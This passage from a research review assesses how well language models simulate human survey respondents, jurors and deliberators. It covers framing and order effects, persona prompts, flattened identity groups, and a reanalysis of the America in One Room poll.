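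Someone who cares only about surviving should pick A under either wording, so switching to B would be a mistake. For someone who cares about others, B makes sense only if other people's lives depend on the vote, and only the group wording makes that explicit. Part of the 64.5-point rise may therefore be a reasonable response to extra information, which would make the change in wording closer to emphasis framing than to equivalence framing. A stricter test would state in both versions what happens to A voters and B voters when B wins and when it loses. In the disease problem, describing the certain programme more fully removed the framing effect in people.

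Wang and Zhang tested no people, so we don't know whether human voters would shift as much. The size of the shift varied by model family. When the wording changed from personal to group, the share choosing B rose from 25% to 35% for DeepSeek's models and from 0% to 100% for Mistral's. Many responses from Claude's models did not clearly choose A or B, but of those that did, all 210 under the personal wording chose A and all 200 under the group wording chose B.

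Wang and Zhang also hypothesized that isolation strengthens framing effects, because models that cannot communicate have only the prompt to rely on. Their experiment did not test this hypothesis, because it had no condition in which the models could communicate.

### More to read before choosing

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave six models four scenarios, each worded both as a gain and as a loss, with the same options and outcomes in both wordings. The scenarios follow the pattern of the disease problem and concern an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. The safe option saves a third of what is at stake for certain, and the risky option saves everything or nothing. In some runs, the models chose straight away. In others, they could first read up to two, three or four of seven information cards on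 matters such as cost, timing and side effects.

The table gives the framing gap, which is the share of safe choices under gain wording minus the share under loss wording, in percentage points. Chandramouli and Gernand ran the models in November 2026.

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
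| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

With no cards, the gaps range from roughly the human average for problems of this type (22 to 26 points) to about three times that, and all are in the same direction as the human gap. This experiment gives the clearest sign of magnification in this section.

The cards reduced the gap in most models. In their written analysis plan, Chandramouli and Gernand counted a gap as small only if its whole confidence interval fell within a 10-point limit. With four cards, only GPT-4.1 met that standard. GPT-4o-mini's gap was larger with four cards than with none.

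Even where the gap shrank, the models may not have become less sensitive to wording. Most of the information on the cards counts against the risky option. Under gain wording, the models already chose the safe option 83% to 100% of the time without cards, so the cards could not raise that share much. They could raise it more under loss wording, where GPT-4.1's share of safe choices rose from 38% to 96%. Cards that favoured the gamble would help show whether the information weakened the framing effect or outweighed it. The format of the request also changed between no cards and two, because the models now had to choose cards first. Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge both problems.

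Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original scenarios and cards to 198 students. Decisions made after opening one card or none showed a 19-point gap, while decisions made after opening more showed no clear gap. However, every student read about the outbreak and the fund as gains, and then about the storm and the wildfire as losses, so the 19-point gap mixes the effects of wording, topic and order. The students also chose how many cards to open, and those who opened more may have differed from the rest to begin with. The researchers therefore treat the human comparison as exploratory and do not claim that the cards reduced framing effects in people.

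### Reasoning models and mirrored gambles

All six models in the card experiment answered without first working through the problem. Reasoning models, which developers train to solve mathematical problems step by step, may behave differently. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared how 20 models and 360 Americans chose between pairs of gambles, and the models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose much as someone maximizing the expected payoff would. The order of the options and gain–loss framing hardly affected them, but strongly affected conversational models such as GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers were surprised to find that people were closer to the reasoning models in their sensitivity to both order and framing.

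The framing result needs care, because Ge and colleagues did not measure framing in the way that the disease problem does. Let p(gain) be the share choosing a particular option when the payoffs are gains, and p(loss) the share choosing it when they are losses. Their frame-consistency score is the average over all problems of:

1 − |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

The score is highest when choices reverse exactly between gains and losses. This scoring makes sense if the loss version turns a 70% chance of winning $100 into a 70% chance of losing $100, because anyone who prefers the larger expected gain should also prefer the smaller expected loss. But winning $100 and losing $100 are different outcomes, so such a comparison is not equivalence framing.

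The two measures differ widely on the 1981 disease figures. The certain programme was chosen by 72% of people under one wording and 22% under the other, where the remaining 78% chose the alternative. The formula therefore gives 1 − |0.72 − 0.78| = 0.94, a nearly perfect consistency score despite a 50-point framing effect. A group that splits evenly on every question scores the maximum of 1. This may partly explain why people appeared so consistent, since the choice model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the human data implies that people chose almost at random between explicitly described losses.

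The order result does not have this weakness, because swapping two gambles leaves both unchanged. The evidence that reasoning models are unaffected by the order of options is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are unaffected by a change from lives saved to lives lost. Comparisons of related open models suggest that training matters. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like a conversational model, while the version trained on mathematics behaved like a reasoning model.

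The reasoning models gave steadier answers but were still not good stand-ins for people. Their choices correlated at 0.86 or more with those of a payoff maximizer, compared with 0.14 for people. Among the leading commercial and open models, Claude Haiku 4.5, a conversational model, came closest to people, with a correlation of only 0.42. These figures come from three basic pairs of gambles, which Ge and colleagues think were especially likely to lead people to depart from payoff maximization.

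### When a model may know the experiment

A model's training data probably contains many descriptions of the disease problem, including how people answered it. A model that shows the framing effect may therefore be reproducing a result it has read about rather than responding to the wording. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tried to separate these two explanations by running several classic experiments in four versions. The instructions either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and the task was either the textbook one or a new one with the same structure but invented content.

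The most striking result came from simulating Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. In the original, a participant says which of three lines matches another in length after several accomplices of the experimenter have all given the same wrong answer. Bose puts the human rate of conformity at about 37%. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the instructions did not name the experiment. When they did, it conformed in 83.3% of trials on the textbook task and 39.2% on the new one. In its conforming responses, the model stated the correct answer before giving the group's wrong one. A researcher who ran only the named textbook version would have concluded that the model conforms more than twice as often as people do. Two Llama models almost never conformed in any of the four versions.

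Bose ran the framing experiment on gpt-oss-120B alone. The effect appeared only when the instructions named the experiment, and it was larger on invented content than on the textbook disease problem. Memorized answers to that problem cannot explain this pattern. The model may instead have reproduced what it had learned about framing research in general. Bose also considers a simpler explanation: naming an experiment can work as an instruction. For example, telling a model it is in a conformity study gives it a strong hint about what to do. Giving the experiment a false name could test whether the model follows the name or the task, but Bose has not yet done this.

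A model could also recognize the famous problem and answer both versions alike, which would hide a framing effect. Researchers can reduce the risk by writing new material. Ge and colleagues used gambles that resemble the classic ones without copying them. Chandramouli and Gernand kept 600 lives at stake in their outbreak scenario and acknowledge that they cannot test whether any model had already seen their scenarios.

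### The order of evidence in criminal cases

When people deliberate, the order of the evidence can affect their conclusion. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT with six simplified Polish criminal cases. In an earlier experiment by Wojciechowski and colleagues, judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people without legal training rated the same cases and gave higher final ratings of guilt when the incriminating evidence came last.

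Bessis and colleagues gave English translations to GPT-4o (the May 2024 version) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025). Each model read either the incriminating or the exonerating evidence first and then rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. In some trials, it also rated guilt after the first part. The evidence was the same in every version of a case.

The order of the items had a robust effect on GPT-4o's ratings and a weaker one on GPT-5.2's. Asking for an interim rating also changed GPT-4o's final ratings, but not in the way it changed people's in earlier research, where those who had judged one item gave a more extreme judgment of the next. GPT-4o therefore resembled people more closely in its response to order than in its response to interim ratings, and a single overall score for bias would obscure this difference. Prompts that stressed legal expertise, careful deliberation or explicit justification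 made little consistent difference.

A model and a person may show the same order effect for different reasons. One explanation for the human effect is that jurors remember the latest evidence best. A model still has the whole case in its prompt when it gives its final rating, so forgetting the earlier evidence is not an obvious explanation for the model's effect.

The legal experiment suggests that including interim ratings or other earlier answers in a simulated deliberation could change the final verdict, and not necessarily in the way it would change a human one. Jang and colleagues keep participants' earlier votes out of the transcript, and Wali and Tayyab never show the model its first answer.

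### Subtracting ordinary variation

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) repeated each request to separate framing effects from run-to-run variation. They described a probability as, for example, a 60% chance of a good outcome or a 40% chance of not achieving it, and asked for a recommendation of yes, no or uncertain. In a test with three models and 32 scenarios, they ran each framing three times, which gave three pairs of answers within each framing and nine across the two. If framing makes no difference, pairs should disagree as often across framings as within one, on average.

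Suppose a model recommends "yes" 70% of the time and "uncertain" 30% of the time under gain wording, but 40% and 60% of the time under loss wording. Two answers from different framings will disagree 54% of the time. Answers from the same framing also disagree, 42% of the time under gain wording and 48% under loss wording, for an average of 45%. A researcher who ran each version once might attribute the whole 54% to framing, though framing adds only 9 points to the ordinary variation. In general, if pₖ and qₖ are the shares giving answer k under the two framings, the amount framing adds is ½Σ(pₖ − qₖ)².

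Zhang and colleagues found that answers disagreed much more across framings than within them. One of the three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also among the reasoning models that hardly responded to gains and losses in Ge and colleagues' experiment. Training in mathematical reasoning may therefore not keep a model's answers consistent when the same probability is worded differently.

*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) added a baseline of plain paraphrases, because repeated runs cannot show how much a harmless rewording would change the answer. It tested three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Retelling a scenario in language that favoured certain values flipped 36% to 47% of decisions, compared with 18% to 22% for paraphrases. These retellings are closer to emphasis framing, since one of them turns a post with "harmful ideology" into a contested idea that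 opens a debate. More vivid wording flipped 9% to 17% of decisions, compared with 11% to 19% for paraphrases, so on this measure vividness had no more effect than plain rewording. However, it produced more flips that came with a large change in the distribution of answers.

### One answer is not a deliberation

Rewording one question isolates the effect of the wording because nothing else changes between the two requests. It also leaves out things that can weaken a framing effect when people deliberate, above all someone who describes the problem differently. In the human experiments, framing effects faded in groups whose members had read competing versions. GPT-4o-mini's 60-point gap might also close if another speaker described the lives saved as lives lost. The card experiment gives some reason to doubt this. Some cards described outcomes as saved and others as lost, but the model's gap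 was still 66 points when it opened four of them.

Simulated citizens that all run on one model may share its lean towards "no", and averaging the votes of 640 of them will not remove it. Discussion could strengthen the lean if participants give one another reasons for voting "no", or weaken it if they respond to the arguments instead of the form of the question. An experiment in which the model gives only a single answer cannot show which will happen.

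Most of these experiments also tested the model as its developer supplies it, without the persona prompt that a simulated citizen is given. Such a prompt can change the result greatly. When Bose added one sentence describing the participant as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony, Llama 3.3 70B's conformity on the named textbook version of Asch's task rose from 0.4% to 46.2%.

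## Experiments that change the description of the simulated person

Bose's sentence about a warm, cooperative participant is a very short persona prompt. Most researchers write longer ones. Jang and colleagues told GPT-6-sol that it was a South Korean citizen of a given age, sex, region, education, occupation and household, and then gave it a background story. They took the profiles from a public collection of fictional Koreans, choosing four for every combination of sex, age group, education and region.

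To measure what such a description contributes, researchers ask the model the same question with and without it and compare both results with a survey of real people. The prompt without the description differs between studies. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), it still tells the model that it is simulating a survey respondent in a particular country and year. In the study by Jang and colleagues, it adds only an instruction on how to format the answer. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026), the persona prompt adds both a description and an order to answer "strictly from this persona's point of view", so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the description. Improvements over these different baselines are therefore hard to compare.

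### Four versions of the Korean public

Jang and colleagues asked GPT-6-sol eight policy questions, varying how much they described the simulated person across four levels. The table gives the percentage choosing the first of the two positions named in each row.

| Question | No persona | "Korean citizen" | Demographics | Full narrative | Human survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment or economic growth | 100 | 100 | 95 | 90 | 68 |
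| Penalties or voluntary efforts | 18 | 16 | 38 | 43 | 54 |
| Climate adaptation or renewables | 1 | 19 | 89 | 97 | 70 |
| Solar and wind or recycling technology | 100 | 100 | 76 | 12 | 51 |
| Flexible work or higher parental-leave pay | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61 |
| More childcare or a better curriculum | 100 | 98 | 90 | 79 | 58 |
| Tax breaks or cash for families | 0 | 0 | 15 | 11 | 56 |
| Easier housing loans or reserved housing | 49 | 50 | 97 | 98 | 53 |
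| Mean gap from the survey (points) | 41 | 39 | 30 | 31 | |

The largest swing towards the first position is on climate strategy, where respondents chose whether limited resources should go first to adaptation (defences against floods and heat waves) or to renewable energy. With no persona, GPT-6-sol almost always chose renewables. Calling the respondent a Korean citizen raised the share choosing adaptation to 19%, adding four demographic attributes raised it to 89%, and using the full narrative raised it to 97%. In the survey, 70% chose adaptation, so the simulated share moved from 69 points below the survey figure to 27 points above it with the question unchanged.

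On average, sex, age, education and region account for nearly all of the improvement, and the life stories add nothing. On some questions, though, the stories change the results a lot. They cut simulated support for solar and wind technology from 76% to 12%, or from 25 points above the survey result to 39 points below it. On housing, the model came within 4 points of the survey only when it had no description of the respondent. This match may be accidental, because Jang and colleagues asked that version of the question 80 times with the two positions in random order, and a model that always picked the first position would also end up near 50%.

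They ran the full personas at temperature 0 and the shorter prompts at higher temperatures. The difference in temperature probably matters little, because the full personas' mean gap was still 31 points at temperature 1.

The questionnaire mattered as much as the description. The Koreans in the original survey had picked a first and a second choice from a longer list. When Jang and colleagues gave the full personas that list and scored the answers in the same way, support for adaptation fell from 97% to 50%, and to 42% with the options shuffled. Support for solar and wind technology rose from 12% to 94%. Yet over the seven questions that allow a comparison, the mean gap from the survey barely changed, from 29 points with two positions to 31 with the original list and 33 with the shuffled list. The personas' opinions seem to depend on the combination of description and question, rather than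 being fixed opinions that different questionnaires measure more or less well.

The other five models, including DeepSeek V4.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5, the successor to Claude Haiku 4.5, had mean gaps of 23 to 31 points with full personas. The problem is not specific to Korea, since GPT-6-sol had a mean gap of 33 points with 256 American personas and questions from the Pew Research Center. On four of the five questions, at least 97% of the personas took the same side.

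### Differences between groups and within them

The full personas in Jang and colleagues' study did not reliably show which demographic groups were more supportive than others. A ministry planning a campaign might need only that information, even if the simulation gets the overall share wrong. In 110 comparisons between groups, the personas matched the direction of the human difference in 49, reversed it in 51 and showed no difference in 10. Some of the human differences are tiny, and a second human survey would probably reverse a few of them. But in the 39 comparisons where the human groups differed by more than 5 points, the personas matched the direction in 14 and reversed it in 19.

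For example, 87% of survey respondents with at most a middle-school education put the environment before growth, compared with 68% of those with a graduate degree. Among the personas, the figures were 86% and 98%, respectively. GPT-6-sol may have reproduced a common belief that more educated people care more about the environment, which is the opposite of what this survey found.

The personas also varied less within each demographic group than real people did. On three environmental questions with eight or nine options, two real Koreans of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options 4% to 8% of the time, compared with 46% to 47% for two matching personas with different life stories. A simulated assembly balanced by sex, age, education and region could therefore contain far fewer distinct views than a real assembly with the same makeup.

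*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) found a similar lack of variety in a much larger sample. It compares the answers of 14,000 synthetic respondents, each built from the attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey, with those participants' own answers to 15 attitude questions. The human answers varied along nearly ten effective dimensions, roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe how people differ, while the synthetic answers varied along about five. The paper calls this overdetermination, because the persona fixes the model's answers much more firmly than the same attributes fix a real person's.

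In people, attributes such as gender, age and education accounted for less than 10% of the variance in most subjective labelling tasks, according to work by Hu and Collier cited in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). Political party matters more for political opinions, but models exaggerate its effect. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared simulated Americans with respondents to three US surveys. Party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance in the simulated answers as in the human ones. Simulated answers on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated with each other as human answers were. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most capable of the three models tested, was the most extreme on both measures.

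### Outsiders' descriptions

These errors may come partly from the text from which models learn about groups. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) point out in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that writers seldom state their own race or disability. When a text mentions an identity, the writer may well be someone outside that group. A model told to answer as a blind person may therefore reproduce what sighted people imagine a blind person would say.

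Wang and colleagues tested this with 3,200 human participants, 16 identities and four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna). Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as they thought a member of another group would. For a question about what life is like with a given identity, they compared the models' answers with both sets of human answers, using six measures of similarity for each of the four models, which gave 24 comparisons per persona. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own accounts in 23 comparisons for the White persona, 18 for the persona with impaired vision and 16 for the non-binary persona. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Presumably, few people with impaired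 vision would think this relevant to their view of immigration.

Answers within each group were also too similar, which Wang and colleagues call flattening. They attribute it to training, which rewards a model for giving a high probability to the text that comes next and, in their view, favours the most common answer at the expense of the rest. This explanation seems incomplete. If 60% of women in the training text answer one way and 40% another, the model gets the best average score by assigning probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so perfect training would preserve the minority view. That view could still disappear when the model generates answers, if the program always picks the most likely one. But raising the temperature, which makes less likely answers appear more often, reduced the flattening in this study without removing it, and it did not bring Jang and colleagues' personas any closer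 to the Korean survey. Some of the variety therefore seems to be missing from the model's probabilities. Chatbot fine-tuning could be responsible, though Wang and colleagues make no claim about training on human feedback.

### Labels, names and interviews

A prompt can describe the same identity in many ways. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, sorted the prompts from 47 earlier papers by two features. The first is how the model takes on the role: directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), or by continuing an interview in which the respondent has just stated her gender and race. The second is how the prompt conveys the identity, whether by an ordinary description, by survey categories ("a person of gender 'female'") or by a title and surname such as "Ms. Hernandez". Combining the two features gives nine formats,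 and Lutz and colleagues wrote each in two phrasings to reduce the chance of mistaking an effect of wording for an effect of format.

They tried all nine on five open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families, asking the models to write self-descriptions and social media profiles as personas from 15 combinations of race and gender. For eight of the combinations, they also compared the models' answers to 100 Pew questions with those of Americans in the same groups. Interviews and names produced less stereotyped text, a closer match to the survey and smaller differences in quality between groups. The smallest OLMo model, with 7 billion parameters, did better than Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, so choosing a larger model doesn't remove the need to test the prompt. One conspicuous stereotype was that up to 10.5% of the texts written as Hispanic personas were in a language other than English,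 compared with at most 0.8% for any other racial or ethnic group, although every prompt was in English.

Names may help because, as Wang and colleagues argue, people often sign what they write, so a name appears next to its owner's own words more often than a label such as "Black man" does. In their experiment, names such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers of Black personas closer to what Black participants wrote, though not all the way. However, Lutz and colleagues used ten names for each group, while a label stays the same in every request, so the variety of names may explain part of any added variety in the self-descriptions. A name also suggests things that the label leaves out, such as age or class, so replacing one with the other is not purely equivalence framing. Names also don't help with simulating blind or non-binary people, because readers cannot infer those identities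 from a name.

The description does not matter in every task. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) simulated users' first clicks on an interface and found that detailed personas did no better than nondescript ones. Wang and colleagues likewise found that identity made little difference when models judged whether a message was offensive. The description is more likely to matter for opinions on public policy, because the training data contains many claims about which kinds of people hold which views.

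### Jurors and the defendant's statement

A persona can also affect how a simulated participant reacts to a message. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) introduced JuryBench, a set of 500 disputed US criminal cases that GPT-5.4 wrote and a practising lawyer reviewed. Each case has two possible defendants, one who fits a common stereotype and one who contradicts it. GPT-5.4 also wrote 12 juror profiles, spread evenly from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Twenty models judged every case as each juror, with and without a statement of about 15 sentences from the defendant. Wu compared the verdicts on a severity scale from 0 (not guilty) to 15.

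Across the models, conservative jurors gave the harshest verdicts and liberal jurors the most lenient, with neutral jurors in between. The statement of remorse left 68% to 86% of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model. It made the average verdict harsher in 15 of the 20 models, sometimes because a juror took remorse as an admission of guilt. The average change ranged from 0.55 points more lenient for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.59 points harsher for Qwen3. Some verdicts might have changed on a second run even without the statement. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, softened 7.4% of its verdicts and hardened 7.0%, which random variation could produce.

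Wu also measured how well each defendant's background matched each juror's ideology. GPT-5.4 rated whether the background would appeal more to liberals or to conservatives, an expert checked the ratings, and Wu multiplied each rating by the juror's ideology score. In most models, a better match was associated with a more lenient shift after the statement. The match predicted this shift more consistently than the statement's emotional force or remorse did.

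The prompts may have produced part of this result. Wu asked GPT-5.4 to include each juror's likely perspective in the profile, and one liberal juror's profile describes her as "likely to emphasize defendant rights". The verdict instructions also say that the juror's background may affect the decision. A model that follows these hints will make liberal jurors lenient even if it has learned nothing about how liberals behave on juries.

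Wu compared the models with twelve Americans without legal training, who judged 25 of the cases before and after reading the statement. The participants left 70% of their verdicts unchanged and became 0.29 points harsher on average, while the models' average changes on the same cases ranged from 0.50 points more lenient to 0.92 points harsher. But nearly all of the participants placed themselves close to the political centre, so Wu could not test whether ideology, or a match with the defendant, affects people as it does the models. JuryBench's simulated jurors also decided alone, whereas most American juries must reach a unanimous verdict through discussion.

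### How the persona changes a framing effect

Bang and colleagues provide the missing human comparison for political arguments. They simulated 400 Americans reading each of Hopkins and Mummolo's four arguments and compared their answers on spending with those of simulated people who had read nothing. The human results came from a replication of Hopkins and Mummolo's experiment, in which an argument moved people's answers on the issue it addressed by an average of 0.10 standard deviations.

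A plain demographic persona in this study gives age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Bang and colleagues built a richer version by adding three kinds of information:

- A level of political engagement, which is high for 25% of personas, middling for 35% and low for 40%.
- The importance of each of six values, such as tradition, security and achievement.
- For each issue in the survey, whether the person is more liberal or more conservative than others who share their general politics.

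They drew all three at random and did not use any real respondent's answers. They made departures from the party line depend on engagement because political scientists have found that people who follow politics closely hold more consistent opinions. Highly engaged personas have no stated departures. Moderately engaged personas agree with their political allies on 48% of issues, and those with low engagement agree on 19%. For example, a liberal Democrat who rarely follows politics might be somewhat conservative on climate policy and noticeably more liberal than her allies on banking.

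The table shows framing effects for two open models, before any statistical correction of the answers. The effect is the average shift on the issue the argument addressed, in human standard deviations. The correlation compares the simulated and human shifts across all 20 combinations of four arguments and five spending questions.

| Model and persona | Effect | Magnitude ratio | Correlation with human pattern |
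|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.10 | 1 | |
| Qwen3.8-27B, demographic | 0.64 | 6.3 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, richer | 0.39 | 3.8 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-4-26B, demographic | 0.45 | 4.4 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-4-26B, richer | 0.31 | 3.1 | 0.70 |

With the richer description, Qwen's excess over the human effect fell by a little under half and Gemma's by about 40%. The effects were still three to four times too large.

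Qwen's result is the clearest evidence of magnification in experiments on simulated individuals. It concerns an effect that people also show, unlike the lean towards "no", and the human effect is small enough that a simulator has plenty of room to exceed it. The arguments that moved people most on a given question also tended to move Qwen most. The correlation of 0.85 is high, given that noise in the human data would keep even a perfect simulator below 1.

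The evidence still does not establish a constant multiplier, because a correlation is not affected by a shift that the model adds to every answer regardless of the argument. The arguments probably also moved Qwen's answers on issues they did not address, where Hopkins and Mummolo found little movement in people. With demographic personas, Qwen's typical (root-mean-square) error across all 20 combinations was 0.44 standard deviations. It would have been about 0.24 if Qwen had overreacted only on the four issues that the arguments addressed, by a similar amount on each. The movement on other issues could be a magnified version of small human spillovers or a response to the general political slant of the text.

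The multiplier can also vary within a model. Qwen's ratio fell from 6.3 to 3.8 when only the persona changed, so a factor that corrects for the excess with one persona prompt would be wrong for another. Gemma's weaker correlations make a simple correction even less promising.

It is unclear which part of the richer description reduced the effect. The personas state a leaning on each issue in the survey, which leaves less room for the argument to change the answer. A longer prompt might also weaken the argument's effect, whatever the added text says. In a study of correlations between opinions, Bang and colleagues tested irrelevant details, such as hobbies and routines, and found that these details did not help. Running the same control on the framing experiment would show whether the stated leanings matter there.

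### Matching a survey and predicting a change

A survey records what people answer at one moment. A simulator can match the totals without reproducing people's reasons or changing its answers when people would change theirs, as Bang and colleagues' experiment shows. In one version, they adjusted the simulated answers so that simulated people who had read no argument gave the same distribution of answers as a human sample, then applied the same adjustment to those who had read one. Qwen's demographic personas now agreed with the survey by construction, but the arguments moved them 6.8 times as much as they moved people, slightly more than before the adjustment. The richer personas moved 4.6 times as much as people.

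Simulated answers can also change when the personas have received no new information. Bang and colleagues used a survey in which Americans answered the same questions twice, ten days apart, and 8.1% of the answers crossed the midpoint of the scale. They tried several common ways of making Qwen's personas more varied, including life stories, higher temperatures and instructions to avoid party stereotypes. Between 14.9% and 18.1% of those personas' answers crossed the midpoint from one draw to the next. Qwen's richer personas came close to the human rate, at 7.4%, but only after Bang and colleagues sharpened the probabilities, which turns a 60% preference for one of two answers into about 94%. With the same sharpening, Gemma's richer personas crossed the midpoint in only 0.4% of cases. A before-and-after poll of simulated citizens could therefore show about twice the human rate of switching,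 or almost none, even if they received no briefing between the two rounds.

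## Experiments that give people and simulated people the same briefing

In Bang and colleagues' repeated surveys, simulated Americans changed their answers without receiving new information. A briefing gives them a reason to change, and the most direct way to judge their response is to compare it with the response of real people given the same briefing.

### America in One Room

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on a deliberative poll that brought 526 registered voters from across the United States to Dallas in September 2019. The participants received arguments for and against 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Over four days, they held discussions in groups of about 13 and attended expert panels, then answered the questionnaire again. A control group of 844 voters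 answered essentially the same questionnaire twice without taking part.

Opinions on some proposals changed substantially. Support among Republicans for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and support among Democrats for giving every newborn a government-funded bond fell from 62% to 21%. Democrats and Republicans also felt warmer toward each other. On a 100-point scale, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' average rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. In the control group, these ratings moved by less than a point.

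Fishkin and colleagues attribute the warmer feelings to contact. Prejudice between groups tends to fall when their members meet as equals and work on a common task with institutional support. Someone who reads a briefing alone has no such contact. In earlier deliberative polls that separated the parts of the process, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all.

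### The same questions for 526 personas

Wali and Tayyab built one persona for each participant in Dallas. They kept 72 of the questionnaire's 107 items: 47 on policy, nine on facts, seven on values, four on the respondent's own political influence and five on the other party. They left out the warmth ratings, so they measured hostility with only the five items on the other party. These are statements about "those people", such as "They just don't know enough", rated from 0 (disagree) to 10 (agree).

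The prompt for the first answer contains the question, the scale, the description of the person and a request to reply with only a number. The prompt for the second answer adds the briefing at the start. Wali and Tayyab ran the models at temperature 0 in December 2025 and January 2026, with GPT-5.1's reasoning switched off. GPT-5.1 answered all 72 questions as all 526 personas, and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 20 of the questions. The other three models answered 20 questions as 100 personas. All five models now have successors.

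The table gives the average shift on the five statements. Wali and Tayyab read a negative shift as a fall in hostility.

| | Belief shift | Magnitude ratio |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.21 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | −2.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | 6.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | −0.1 |

Wali and Tayyab call GPT-5.1's result a reversal because its personas became more hostile after a balanced briefing. This happened among Democratic, Republican and Independent personas alike, so a simple bias against one party cannot explain it. Gemini, Claude and Llama overshot, and DeepSeek was rigid. An agency that relied on GPT-5.1 would conclude that deliberation sets people against each other, while one that relied on Gemini would greatly overestimate the effect of a briefing.

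On policy questions, the models' average shifts were much closer to those of people. GPT-5.1's differed by 0.04 points and Gemini's by 0.28, although errors in opposite directions can cancel out in such averages. GPT-5.1 shifted in the opposite direction from people on 12 of the 47 policy questions, compared with four of the five hostility statements.

As Wali and Tayyab acknowledge, the ratios above compare people who took part in the whole event with personas that had only the text. If reading alone hardly changes people's views, an accurate briefing-only simulation may show an average change close to zero, and DeepSeek's average may be the most realistic of the five. DeepSeek would still simulate individuals poorly, because 97% of its hostility ratings moved by less than a point, compared with 25% of the human ratings.

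Real people who talked to a language model alone may offer a closer comparison. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, participants who discussed proposals from America in One Room with a chatbot changed their answers by an average of 0.94 points on the same scale, ignoring direction. In Wali and Tayyab's data from Dallas, people's answers to policy questions changed by an average of 1.98 points. The chatbot participants answered before and after a single conversation, so the presence of a group is not the only difference between the two studies.

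### Five statements, one of them friendly

The human average of −0.21 has a flaw that changes the ratios. Four of the statements are unfriendly, but the fifth is a concession that the other side has "good reasons", even if there are better ones against them. People agreed with this statement much more after the event, and the published average wrongly counts that as a rise in hostility rather than a fall.

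| Statement about "those people" | People | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't know enough | −0.01 | +1.28 | −1.18 |
| Believe untrue things | −0.30 | +0.46 | −2.37 |
| Are not thinking clearly | −1.41 | +0.17 | −3.25 |
| Have good reasons (friendly) | +1.01 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Look out for their own interests | −0.35 | +0.67 | +0.13 |
| Published mean | −0.21 | +0.50 | −1.36 |
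| Mean with the friendly statement reversed | −0.62 | +0.53 | −1.31 |

With the friendly statement reversed, Gemini's ratio falls from 6.5 to 2.1. Wali and Tayyab do not report Claude's and Llama's results by statement. If those models also barely moved on the friendly statement, their ratios would be about 1.7 and 2.3. The finding that three models exaggerate human shifts by five to seven times therefore depends a good deal on how the human average was calculated. GPT-5.1's reversal remains after the correction.

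Gemini's remaining excess also varied from statement to statement. Its shift was 2.3 times the human shift on "not thinking clearly" and 7.9 times on "believe untrue things", and it went in the opposite direction to the human shift on two other statements. No single scaling factor would therefore recover the human answers here, although Wali and Tayyab advise practitioners to estimate one for a model that overshoots.

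The reversal is also less uniform than the count of four statements out of five suggests. On "don't know enough", people's average did not move, so there was no human shift for GPT-5.1 to reverse. On "not thinking clearly", its Democratic and Republican personas shifted by −0.60 and −0.20, the same direction as people. The average is positive only because the 200 Independent personas shifted by +1.16, and an Independent has no obvious opposing party. The clearest reversals are on the statements about untrue beliefs and self-interest.

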